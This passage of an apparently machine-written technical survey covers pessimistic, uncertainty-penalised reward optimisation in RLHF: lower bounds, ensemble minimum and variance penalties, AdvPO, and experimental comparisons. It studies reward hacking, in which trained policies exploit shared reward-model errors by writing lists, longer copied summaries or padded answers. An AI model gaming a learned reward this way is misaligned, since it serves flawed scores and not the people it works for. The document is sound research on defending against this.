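The random pairs recommended earlier for finding hidden errors remain useful when the model changes. The team can check whether active selection saves any labels by also training a model on an equally large random sample.

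## Using lower bounds to select responses and train policies

Developers can use intervals to choose which response to return, or which responses to train a policy towards. Pessimism means making these choices using the lower end of each interval instead of the estimate. This counters a bias that appears whenever we select the option with the highest estimate.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

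Suppose a prompt has 21 candidate responses. One is of a familiar kind and has a true reward of 1, estimated with a normal error of standard deviation 0.1. The other 20 are unfamiliar and have a true reward of 0, estimated with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1. No single estimate is biased, but the largest of the 20 errors averages about 1.9, so an unfamiliar response has the highest estimate 96% of the time.

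A lower-bound rule picks the response whose estimated reward minus 1.96 standard errors is highest. The familiar response has a lower bound of about 0.8, and an unfamiliar one beats it only if its error exceeds about 2.8. The rule picks an unfamiliar response only 6% of the time.

The same caution can also lead us to miss a good response. If one of the unfamiliar responses had a true reward of 2, we would select it 56% of the time by choosing the highest estimate, but only 22% of the time by choosing the highest lower bound.

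In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) describe two responses, one of which has a slightly higher estimated reward but is much more uncertain. They consider the other the more reasonable choice, which makes sense only if we don't fully trust the estimates. If the estimates were averages under a correct posterior, the response with the higher estimate would be better on average even after selection, and subtracting a margin could only lower the expected reward. Reward models rarely meet this condition. Maximum likelihood does not shrink poorly measured weights towards zero as a posterior mean would, and for unfamiliar responses the posterior depends mostly on the choice of prior.

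### What a pessimistic policy can lose

Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's true average reward and $\hat J(\pi)$ a lower bound on it. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest lower bound. For any comparison policy $\pi$,

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The second bracket is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ has the highest lower bound. The third is at most zero because a lower bound cannot exceed the true value, so only the first bracket can be positive. If $\hat J(\pi)$ is an estimate minus a margin $m(\pi)$, and the true value is within that margin of the estimate, the loss is at most $2m(\pi)$.

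For a policy that maximises the estimate itself, the same steps give a limit of $m(\pi)+m(\hat\pi)$. The extra term, $m(\hat\pi)$, is the margin of the policy the search finds, and a search for high estimates tends to find policies with large errors. This term is only sure to be small if the comparisons provide good data support for every policy the search might find. Barla and colleagues note that guarantees for DPO have this weakness. A pessimistic policy needs data support only for one good comparison policy.

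The third bracket is at most zero only if the lower bound holds for $\hat\pi$, which we select after fitting the reward model. The bound must therefore hold for every candidate policy at once, so a 95% interval for one policy chosen in advance is not enough.

### The maximum-likelihood policy can fail

Zhu and colleagues apply this argument to rewards that are linear in fixed features. They take the lowest average reward that any weight vector in their finite-sample confidence ellipsoid gives the policy:

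$$\hat J(\pi)=\hat\theta^\top u-f\sqrt{u^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}u},\qquad u=\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x,\pi(x))\big]-v.$$

Here $f$ is the radius of the ellipsoid and $v$ is the reference vector introduced earlier. With high probability, the policy that maximises $\hat J$ falls short of the comparison policy by at most $2f$ times the square-root term evaluated at the comparison policy. For a suitable $\lambda$, the radius shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$ for $d$ features and $n$ comparisons. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, for a given level of data support, no method can guarantee a faster rate.

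They use an example with four responses to show that the plain maximum-likelihood policy can fail. The true weights of the two relevant features are −1 and 0.1. The data contain $n-1$ comparisons of A with B and one comparison of B with C. The last column gives the square root in the formula when $n=1{,}000$, $v=0$ and $\lambda$ is negligible.

| Response | Features | True reward | Width before multiplying by $f$ |
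|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 31.6 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 31.6 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Only the comparison of B with C informs the first weight. C is better by one unit, but people choose B 27% of the time. When that happens, the fitted first weight is positive, so the model ranks A above D and B above C. The policy then picks A or B and loses at least 1 unit of reward compared with D. More comparisons of A with B don't help, so the expected loss stays above 0.26 for any $n$. The theorem gives a weaker bound of 0.1.

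The widths of A and B grow like $\sqrt n$, which cancels the shrinking radius, so their penalties never disappear. D's penalty falls like $1/\sqrt n$, and so does the pessimistic policy's loss. No one has compared D with any alternative, but the data support D because it differs from C in the same way that A differs from B.

If the best policy has poor data support, the theorem gives only a weak bound on the loss relative to it. But the theorem holds for any comparison policy, so the pessimistic policy still performs nearly as well as the best well-supported policy.

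### Pessimistic best-of-N

The simplest use of a lower bound requires no policy training. Liu, Lu and Sun generate $N$ answers to a prompt and return the one with the highest value of

$$\hat r(x,y)-q\sqrt{\phi(x,y)^\top S\,\phi(x,y)},$$

where $S$ is the covariance of the fitted weights, including the uncertainty from estimating annotators' rationality. They prove that the average loss relative to the best of the $N$ answers shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so four times as many comparisons halve the bound. The bound depends on the features of the best answers only, as the three-bracket argument implies.

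As printed, however, the theorem averages the best answers' features over prompts before computing the width, which does not suit a rule that chooses an answer separately for each prompt. If the best answers to two equally common prompts had opposite feature vectors, their average would be zero and the printed bound would rule out any loss, even though the rule could still choose wrongly. Averaging the widths over prompts instead gives a valid bound with the same $1/\sqrt n$ rate.

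The proof requires the confidence region to contain the whole weight vector, so the multiplier $q$ must be about 46 for the 2,048 features in their language-model experiment. For 16 answers generated independently of the reward model's errors, a Bonferroni correction needs a multiplier of only about 2.95. Best-of-N selection can therefore use a much smaller multiplier than policy training, which can reach any response.

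### The minimum and the variance penalty

With an ensemble, developers can form a pessimistic reward without a covariance matrix. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, define three ways to combine the scores $r_1,\dots,r_K$ that the members give a response:

| Rule | Reward used for selection or training |
|---|---|
| Mean | $\bar r$ |
| Worst case | $\min_k r_k$ |
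| Uncertainty-weighted | $\bar r-\lambda s^2$, where $s^2$ is the variance of the scores |

The ensemble mean is not pessimistic, because one member that greatly overrates a response can raise the mean enough for the policy to exploit the error. The minimum prevents this as long as at least one member does not overrate the response. It has no setting to tune, but Coste and colleagues warn that it can be conservative enough to reduce performance.

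The minimum score becomes a more conservative lower bound as the ensemble grows. For normally distributed scores, it lies on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean with five members and 1.54 below with ten. In the ideal case where the true reward is one more draw from the same distribution, it is equally likely to take any rank among the scores, so the minimum of five scores exceeds it one time in six. This happens more often if the members share errors.

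Both pessimistic rules need the centred scores described in the section on ensembles. Without centring, a member whose scores are all 10 units lower than the others' always gives the minimum, so the ensemble acts like that one model.

The uncertainty-weighted rule subtracts a multiple of the variance, whereas a confidence bound subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation. With $\lambda=0.5$, the value Coste and colleagues use for best-of-N, the penalty is 0.125 (a quarter of a standard deviation) when the standard deviation is 0.5, and 8 (two standard deviations) when it is 4. Compared with a confidence bound, the rule therefore penalizes small disagreements less and large ones more. The effect of $\lambda$ also depends on the unit of reward, since doubling all the scores quadruples the variance.

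Barla and colleagues apply the minimum to policies instead of reward models. Their method, PEPO, uses a variant of DPO to train several policies on separate parts of the data. It then gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability any of them assigns it, apart from a centring factor. Suppose one policy gives response A 60% and B 40%, and another gives A 60% and C 40%. The lowest probabilities are 60% for A and zero for B and C, so the combined policy always answers A. To sample from it, PEPO draws a response from one policy and accepts it with a probability that depends on how much the others agree. In this example, it accepts 60% of draws. Prompts on which the policies disagree take longer to answer. For a finite set of prompts and responses, Barla and colleagues prove a guarantee that only requires the data to cover the comparison policy.

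### One worst case for the whole policy

Penalising each response separately can exaggerate the uncertainty of a policy's average reward. Zhang and colleagues avoid this in AdvPO by looking for a single weight vector that is worst for the policy as a whole:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\|\theta-\hat\theta\|_M\le b}\ \theta^\top u(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $u(\pi)$ is the average embedding of the policy's responses minus the average embedding of a set of reference responses. The inner minimum has a simple solution:

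$$\theta=\hat\theta-\frac{b\,M^{-1}u}{\sqrt{u^\top M^{-1}u}},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \hat\theta^\top u-b\sqrt{u^\top M^{-1}u}.$$

This has the same form as the lower bound of Zhu and colleagues, with a KL penalty added. In training, the reward for each response $y$ is its estimated reward minus $b\,e(x,y)^\top M^{-1}u/\sqrt{u^\top M^{-1}u}$, where $e(x,y)$ is its embedding. The subtracted term is largest for responses that push the policy's average embedding further in the uncertain direction it has already moved, and it changes as the policy changes. As explained earlier, $M$ should be replaced by a matrix built from feature differences, such as $H$.

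The earlier example with $H=\mathrm{diag}(25,1)$ and fitted weights of 0.4 for detail and formality shows how much the shared worst case helps. Suppose every response from the policy is one unit more detailed than its reference, half are one unit more formal, and half are one unit less formal. The estimated average gap is 0.4. Each response has a margin of ±2.0, so averaging the separate lower bounds gives −1.6. The average feature difference is (1, 0), so the shared worst case gives a lower bound of 0.4 − 0.39 = 0.01.

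Using separate penalties means assuming that the weight on formality is too high for formal responses and too low for informal ones, which cannot both be true. Zhang and colleagues prove that the shared penalty is never larger than the average of the separate ones, because the length of an average of vectors is at most the average of their lengths. If every response were one unit more formal, the two penalties would be equal, because an error common to all responses does not average out.

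The shared bound applies only to the average, so a policy can have a good lower bound and still produce some responses with very uncertain rewards. If a single bad response could do serious harm, separate bounds are safer.

### Subtracting a reference response

Subtracting the reward of a reference response does not affect which policy is best for a fixed weight vector, but it changes the worst-case weight vector because the uncertainty now applies to the difference between two rewards. The next table uses the same weights and matrix, with the most typical answer as the reference.

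| Response | Features | Estimated reward | Lower bound on its own reward | Lower bound on its gap from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | (2, 2) | 1.6 | −2.4 | 0 |
| More detailed | (3, 2) | 2.0 | −2.1 | 0.01 |
| Less formal | (2, 0) | 0.8 | 0.02 | −4.7 |

Without a reference, pessimism picks the less formal response, even though that response has the lowest estimate and is the only one that differs from the typical answer in formality, the poorly measured feature. This happens because its formality happens to be zero, so the uncertain weight does not affect its score. The bound on the gap avoids this problem and picks the more detailed response. The best-of-N rule of Liu, Lu and Sun can make the same mistake because it uses each response's own features, so subtracting the features of a baseline answer first is better.

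Zhang and colleagues say the reference can be any acceptable answer, such as one that annotators preferred or one from the starting model. They prove that the reference steers the policy in a useful direction if its true average reward is positive. However, a reward learned from comparisons has an arbitrary zero level, so this condition has no fixed meaning for it.

Using the starting policy's own answers as the baseline gives a clearer guarantee. The starting policy's lower bound and KL penalty are then both zero, so the policy that maximises the objective must have a lower bound of at least zero. If the bound is valid, that policy's average reward is no lower than the starting policy's.

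### The effective reward

Hahami and colleagues derive a formula that includes several of these rules. Suppose a reward model gives a distribution $p$ over the possible rewards of a response. Imagine an opponent who replaces $p$ with a less favourable distribution $Q$ but pays a cost of $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)$ for doing so. The effective reward is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

$$\tilde r=\min_Q\ \mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p).$$

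To find it, define $Q^*$ as $p$ multiplied by $e^{-r/\beta}$ and rescaled to sum to one, so that low rewards become more likely. Writing out the KL divergence between $Q$ and $Q^*$ and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

Only the first term on the right depends on $Q$, and its minimum is zero, at $Q=Q^*$. Therefore

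$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

If $p$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expectation is $\exp\big(-\mu/\beta+\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)\big)$, and the effective reward is

$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

This is the uncertainty-weighted rule with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$. The effective reward approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows, because the opponent can change less, and approaches the lowest possible reward as $\beta$ goes to zero. For an ensemble, the lowest possible reward is the minimum across its members.

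If eight members of a ten-model ensemble score a response 2 and the other two score it −1, the mean is 1.4 and the sample variance is 1.6.

| $\beta$ | Exact formula | Gaussian form | Opponent's weight on the two low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 83% |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −6.6 | Nearly 100% |

At $\beta=1$ the Gaussian form is too optimistic, because a normal curve with this variance gives too little weight to the group of low scores. At $\beta=0.1$ it is far too pessimistic, because it subtracts 8 units, or more than six standard deviations, and ends up well below every member's score. Computing the variance with a divisor of ten rather than nine, as Coste and colleagues do, gives 0.68 at $\beta=1$ and −5.8 at $\beta=0.1$, so the choice of divisor does not solve the problem.

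Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian form for small ensembles because they estimate the shape of a distribution poorly. The exact formula, by contrast, can never go below the lowest reward any member predicts, so it tends to be too high when a small ensemble has missed a bad possibility. Computing both takes almost no extra time, and a large difference between them means the result depends mainly on what we assume about very low rewards.

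The minus sign in the formula comes from the decision to guard against an opponent, so the formula does not show that pessimism is correct. Hahami and colleagues also derive a version with the opposite sign, $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, by treating policy training as Bayesian inference. In that version, uncertainty raises the effective reward, to $\mu+\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ in the normal case. Maximising expected reward under $p$ gives an effective reward of $\mu$.

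For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues also chose to use the KL penalty's $\beta$ for the opponent. This ties together two settings that serve different purposes. With $\beta=0.1$, a standard deviation of 0.5 lowers the reward by 1.25. Halving $\beta$ to let the policy move further would double that reduction. Using a separate constant for the opponent avoids this.

### Setting the penalty

A penalty that is the same for every response has no effect, because it cancels when we compare responses. The penalty's effect depends on how much it varies between responses relative to how much their estimated rewards vary.

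With the multipliers from the section on fixed features, caution can quickly prevent any improvement. One extra unit of detail had an estimated gain of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.2, so it has about a 98% chance of helping.

| Multiplier | What it protects | Lower bound on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.96 | One pair chosen in advance | 0.01 |
| 2.45 | Every pair | −0.09 |
| 4.06 | 1,000 listed pairs | −0.41 |
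| 10.1 | Every pair at every sample size | −1.6 |

In the last three rows, the starting policy has a higher lower bound than a policy that adds detail. A smaller change does not help, because halving the change halves both the gain and the margin. The best pessimistic policy is therefore the starting policy, which preserves the guarantee against getting worse but brings no improvement. With a variance penalty on the average gap, some small improvement is always worthwhile, because halving the change halves the gain but cuts the variance to a quarter.

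Zhang and colleagues describe the same trade-off for the radius $b$ of AdvPO's confidence region. If $b$ is too small, the region may exclude the true weights and the policy can still exploit errors, but if it is too large, training becomes overly pessimistic. As described earlier, they tune $b$ partly by using the learned reward for validation prompts. That reward is an unreliable guide to its own errors, and tuning with it tends to result in too small a penalty.

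Human comparisons are a better criterion, and best-of-N sampling makes them easy to use. A team can generate one pool of answers to validation prompts and select from it with several multipliers. People then compare the selected answers with each other and with ordinary answers from the starting model. If a larger multiplier makes the selected answers no better than ordinary ones, it is too large. The best multiplier for best-of-N may be too small for a trained policy, which can move further from familiar responses.

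In policy training, a penalty can also appear to work only because it slows learning. Zhang and colleagues note that subtracting from the reward resembles lowering the learning rate, and they rescale the penalised rewards to correct for this. Comparing policies at the same KL divergence from the starting model is another way to separate the penalty's own effect from that of slower learning.

### How pessimism differs from a KL penalty

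A KL penalty depends on how far the policy moves from the starting model, regardless of what the comparisons have measured. Suppose the starting model produces two rare kinds of response, each once in 10,000 responses. Both have an estimated reward of 5, with a standard error of 0.2 for the first and 2.5 for the second, and all other responses have a reward of zero. With $\beta=1$ and only a KL penalty, training raises each kind to about 1.4% of responses. If we replace the two rewards with lower bounds 1.96 standard errors below the estimates, the first kind rises to about 1% and the second stays near 0.01%. Increasing $\beta$ instead would reduce both kinds equally.

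In *Towards Reliable Alignment* (Gopalan, 2024), ten reward models trained independently on the same preference data disagreed noticeably about a harmless question and answer on Superman. Gopalan describes pessimism as a limit on how far the policy moves in uncertain directions, and explains that this is equivalent to maximising a lower bound on reward. In the linear case, this means maximising $\hat\theta^\top u$ while keeping the width $\sqrt{u^\top H^{-1}u}$ below a fixed limit. A Lagrange multiplier turns the limit into a penalty proportional to the width, which gives the lower bound.

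Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use a penalty between these two kinds. They argue that a KL penalty restricts the policy too tightly because it acts on the probabilities of individual tokens. An unusual wording of a familiar answer can be costly even if the reward model represents both versions in almost the same way. Their penalty, IBL, measures distance in the reward model's internal representation $h$:

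$$\sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma_h^{-1}(h-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma_h$ are the mean and covariance of the starting model's responses. Miao and colleagues state that this is equivalent to pessimism in that representation. The expression resembles the width of a reward gap, with the information matrix replaced by the covariance of what the starting model writes. The two roughly agree if the compared pairs are random samples from the starting model and most reward gaps are small. They can differ greatly otherwise. If the starting model's answers vary widely in formality but no comparison has measured it, IBL treats a change in formality as safe, whereas the width of the gap is large.

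A lower bound also protects only against errors that its width reflects, which excludes errors from shared annotator biases or missing features, as discussed earlier. Liu and colleagues describe overoptimisation, which they call reward hacking, as a problem of deciding with a wrong model. They count the question of when optimising a learned reward remains safe among the field's most important open problems. A KL penalty does not depend on the reward model's uncertainty, so it limits how far the policy can exploit errors that the width does not reflect. This is a good reason to keep a KL penalty when adding a pessimistic one.

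## What uncertainty penalties achieved in experiments

A policy trained with an uncertainty penalty may improve for reasons other than pessimism. Averaging several reward models cancels some of their errors, even without a penalty for disagreement. Staying close to the starting model also helps, and a stronger KL penalty does that without estimating uncertainty. The best test of pessimism therefore compares a penalised ensemble with the plain mean of the same ensemble, using the best KL penalty for each. Two studies from 2023 come close to this test, but their results differ on how much the penalty adds.

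### A gold reward with noisy labels

Coste and colleagues were the first to study ensembles as a defence against overoptimisation in language models. A policy with 1.4 billion parameters wrote two answers to each of 46,000 prompts, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the better one. To imitate disagreement between annotators, they reversed 25% of the labels at random. Each ensemble had five reward models that started from the same pretrained weights and used the same labels, but had different initial output layers and saw the data in a different order.

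The experiments optimised against the ensembles with best-of-N, using up to 12,500 answers per prompt, and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. With noisy labels, best-of-N on the ensemble mean eventually lowered the gold reward, but best-of-N with the minimum or the variance penalty did not. All three rules raised the final gold reward by up to about 75% over single reward models. That percentage is hard to interpret because the gold score has an arbitrary zero, so the table gives win rates, which show how often an ensemble's answer had a higher gold score than a single reward model's answer, with 25% label noise.

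| Optimisation | Size of each reward model | Ensemble mean | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-N | 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-N | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO | 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-N, averaging provides most of the gain over 50%, and the penalty adds between 0.4 and 3.6 points. In PPO, the penalty adds 7 or 8 points, and with the smallest reward models it provides nearly all the gain. The size of the penalty's advantage in PPO is uncertain because win rates vary by three to four points across the five single-model opponents, and no method had more than three training runs.

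Coste and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. With a coefficient of 0.01, both pessimistic rules prevented overoptimisation in PPO without visibly reducing performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent it, which considerably reduced the final gold reward. For their main PPO comparison, with 44-million-parameter reward models, they used the coefficient that worked best for each method. A stronger KL penalty therefore could not replace the ensemble in this setting.

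The design leaves out an important source of error, systematic bias in the labels. The gold model both labels the training data and scores the result, and the errors added to its labels are random. If the labels favored long answers, for example, the scores would too. The gold model can also miss plain mistakes. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a PPO policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty wrote a shorter answer, but placed the airport 70 miles east of the city, when it is much closer and to the south.

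### Ensembles with different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human comparisons of Reddit summaries and chatbot answers. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times for each task. They used the resulting 25 reward models per task and size to compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed.

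The accuracy of the 25 models on held-out comparisons had a standard deviation below one percentage point. Their scores varied much more on responses selected for high scores. When a reward model with 3 billion parameters was used to choose the best of 64 summaries, it scored that summary 2.21 higher than a random one. Other reward models from the same pretraining run scored it 1.96 higher, and models from other runs scored it 1.68 higher. About a quarter of the apparent improvement was therefore specific to one pretraining run, and an ensemble whose members share a pretraining run would fail to detect much of that error.

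Eisenstein and colleagues then trained policies with PPO, using five to seven KL coefficients for most combinations of method and size. The next table gives each method's highest average reward at any coefficient, as scored by a larger T5 reward model. "Penalised" means the mean minus one standard deviation.

| Task | Size of each reward model | Single | Fine-tuning seeds, mean | Fine-tuning seeds, penalised | Pretraining seeds, mean | Pretraining seeds, penalised |
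|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | 220 million | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| Chatbot answers | 770 million | 1.83 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Chatbot answers | 3 billion | 2.32 | 2.56 | 2.48 | 2.65 | 2.69 |
| Summaries | 220 million | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.36 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| Summaries | 770 million | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.58 | 2.04 | 2.02 |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.17 | 2.37 | 2.40 |

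The ensemble mean beats a single reward model in every row. Subtracting the standard deviation raises the best reward in five of the twelve comparisons, lowers it in six and leaves it unchanged in one. Results were similar for best-of-64 selection of summaries. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the selected summary beat an ordinary one 85.3% of the time for a single model, 90.0% for the mean of the pretraining ensemble and 89.5% with the penalty. With the smallest models, the penalty raised the win rate from 72.1% to 73.1%.

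These results also show why an untuned KL penalty is a poor baseline. With a coefficient of 0.025, the policy trained on a single 220-million-parameter reward model for chatbot answers scored −0.35, while the policy trained on the pretraining ensemble's mean scored 1.22. Raising the coefficient to 0.1 increased the single-model policy's score to 1.43. A study that kept the coefficient at 0.025 would have reported a gain of 1.57 from the ensemble, but the gain is 0.32 when each method uses its best coefficient.

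### Errors that every member shares

Ensembles did not stop policies from exploiting errors common to all members. In the human data on chatbot answers, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses. After PPO, about half of the answers were lists when the policy was trained with any of three of the five reward models, or with the ensemble with different pretraining seeds. Policies trained on summary comparisons wrote summaries twice as long and copied more from the post. When the reward was for factual accuracy instead, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

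A very small shared error can have this effect. Suppose the starting policy also writes lists 8% of the time. Raising that share to 50% multiplies the odds by 11.5, whose logarithm is 2.44. With the KL coefficient of 0.05 used in this experiment, the optimal policy reaches 50% if lists earn an extra reward of only 2.44 × 0.05, or 0.12.

An uncertainty penalty leaves most of an error of this kind in place. Suppose the five members overrate lists by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which gives a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.16. Subtracting 1.96 standard deviations from the mean leaves an excess reward of 0.69, and taking the minimum leaves 0.8, both far above 0.12. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that optimisation can move the policy to responses unlike the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

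Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how shared errors affect the mean and the disagreement. If each of $K$ members has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, then

$$\text{variance of the mean's error}=\sigma^2\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\Big),\qquad \text{expected variance between members}=\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

For five members with $\sigma=1$:

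| Correlation between errors | Variance of the mean's error | Expected variance between members |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.10 |

As the correlation $\rho$ between the ensemble members' errors rises, the mean of their reward estimates becomes less accurate and the members disagree less, so the penalty shrinks as the error grows. A large ensemble does not solve this, because the mean's error variance cannot fall below $\rho\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the error variance of each member.

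Afrin and Shihab also bound how much best-of-N selection overstates quality. If the ensemble mean's error has variance $v$ and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the selected response's score exceeds its quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log N}$ on average, apart from any constant that depends only on the prompt. For 64 responses, the bound is 2.9 for a single reward model with error variance 1. Averaging five such models reduces it to 1.3 if their errors are independent, but only to 2.8 if the errors have a correlation of 0.9.

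As explained in the section on ensembles, a shared error can't be detected from the members' scores alone, so an ensemble that rewards lists gives the same scores whether or not people want lists. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) has a similar result for policy training. When the ensemble has a shared bias, the policy still converges, but to the one that is best for the ensemble's biased average reward.

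### AdvPO and the effect of reference answers

Zhang and colleagues tested AdvPO, which penalises the whole policy's average reward, with a single 7-billion-parameter reward model. Its gains therefore cannot come from averaging several reward models. In a first test with a gold reward, they reversed 30% of the training labels and set the KL coefficient to zero to provoke severe overoptimisation. The gold reward rose and then fell under PPO but stayed high under AdvPO. AdvPO also kept the policy closer to the starting model, as a KL penalty would have done, so this test does not show that AdvPO is better than a KL penalty.

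The main test of AdvPO used human comparisons from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset and the Reddit summary dataset, with a KL coefficient of 0.05 for every method. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, with the order swapped. If the two verdicts conflicted or GPT-4 judged the pair a tie, three people voted. The table shows AdvPO's wins and losses on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 summary prompts. Most of the remaining results were ties.

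| Opponent | Dialogue: wins and losses | Summaries: wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31% and 20% | 75% and 18% |
| PPO with reference answers | 35.5% and 25% | 55% and 39% |
| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5% and 30.5% | 74% and 17% |
| PPO with a separate penalty for each response | 36% and 24.5% | 67% and 30% |
| PPO with a penalised ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models | 43% and 30.5% | 77% and 20% |

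Much of AdvPO's advantage on summaries seems to come from the reference answers. AdvPO leads both ordinary PPO and its own version without references by 57 percentage points, but its lead over PPO falls to 16 points when PPO also subtracts the reward of a reference answer. The references may help by making the worst-case calculation less pessimistic and by stabilising training.

PPO with reference answers is the baseline that best isolates the penalty's effect. AdvPO beat it on both datasets, but neither lead is quite significant at the 5% level in a sign test that ignores ties. The combined result, 126 wins and 89 losses, is significant. The method with a separate penalty for each response also beat ordinary PPO, by 33.5% to 27% on dialogue and 50% to 30% on summaries, but only the lead on summaries is significant.

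Part of AdvPO's lead may come from how Zhang and colleagues chose the final policies. For PPO, they kept the version with the highest learned reward on validation prompts, which is likely to favour a version that exploits the reward model's errors. For AdvPO, they also required that uncertainty had not kept rising. Selecting the PPO policy by the same rule would show how much of the gain depends on AdvPO's change to training. They also did not vary the KL coefficient for PPO in this test, or include the plain mean of an ensemble. The penalised ensemble they tested used smaller reward models, so its poor results against AdvPO are weak evidence about ensembles of equal quality.

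### Later methods

Sun, Cheng and colleagues report that a policy trained with PURM, the reward model that outputs a mean and a variance, improved for more steps and reached a higher maximum win rate than policies trained with other reward models. This is weak evidence that penalising epistemic uncertainty helps, because PURM changes both the estimated reward and the penalty, and its variance mainly reflects label noise. Miao and colleagues report that their information-theoretic reward model and IBL penalty reduced overoptimisation across several language models and datasets. This supports IBL's measure of distance from the starting model, but does not test a lower bound based on the comparisons.

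Pan and colleagues claim in their abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, but they have not published policy-training results for it. They designed it for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and standardises their rewards within the group. In their example, a good answer scores 8 and a padded one scores 20. The group's mean is 9, so the good answer's standardised reward is negative (−0.15) and the padded one's is positive (+1.66), and training pushes the policy towards padding.

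UARM multiplies each standardised reward by a weight that approaches zero as the answer's prediction interval widens. This reduces the effect of the padded answer if its interval is wide. The weight also shrinks the negative reward of an uncertain bad answer, so uncertain answers have little effect on training, whereas a lower bound would discourage them. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly reduces a reward's influence when an ensemble's predictions differ or annotators' ratings vary.

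UARM's formula for converting intervals to standard deviations also needs correcting before it is implemented. The formula divides the full width of a 90% interval by 1.645, but for a normal distribution the full width is 2 × 1.645 standard deviations. This doubles the estimated standard deviation and quadruples the variance. If the average of these variances exceeds the variance of rewards within a prompt's group of responses, nearly all the weights fall to zero and the policy learns almost nothing from that prompt.

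### Whether uncertainty rises where the reward falls

A penalty can work only if uncertainty is higher for responses that the reward model overrates. The last-layer width that Zhang and colleagues used met this condition on average over training. Their ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models did not consistently meet it on summaries, and using five such models did not help. In the PPO experiments of Coste and colleagues with noisy labels, the variance between ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised the mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. However, low variance does not guarantee a high true reward if the members share an error.

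In October 2026, Formenti and colleagues measured how well disagreement between models predicts error on individual pairs. They trained five small preference models on separate parts of the UltraFeedback dataset, with labels from a language model. The models' average prediction agreed with the labels for 92.0% of held-out pairs in the tenth with the least disagreement, and for 59.4% in the tenth with the most. A randomly chosen wrong prediction had higher variance across the models than a randomly chosen right one 67% of the time. Disagreement is therefore an informative but far from reliable sign of error on ordinary pairs.

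They then trained two policies to compete, one writing responses that made the ensemble disagree and the other responses that resisted this. They flagged pairs whose variance exceeded a threshold that 10% of pairs from the untrained policies had exceeded. After training, about a third of pairs exceeded it. The ensemble's average preference was wrong on about 44% of flagged pairs before training and 30% after. About half of the errors after training were on unflagged pairs. A given level of disagreement can therefore mean something different once policies train on it, so a threshold or multiplier that works for the starting policy needs checking again later.

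The policy that learned to avoid disagreement gives indirect support for pessimism. Its training objective contained only the disagreement score and a KL penalty, with no reward for being preferred. The labelling model still preferred its responses to those of two policies trained to win comparisons, 54.9% of the time for one and 50.7% for the other. In this small experiment, avoiding disagreement produced responses about as good as training directly on preferences did.

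### How much the penalty adds to averaging

The main studies differ in ways that affect what their results can establish.

| Study | Reward models | Plain mean tested? | KL penalty varied in the main comparison? | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters | Yes | Yes | The gold model that labelled the training data |
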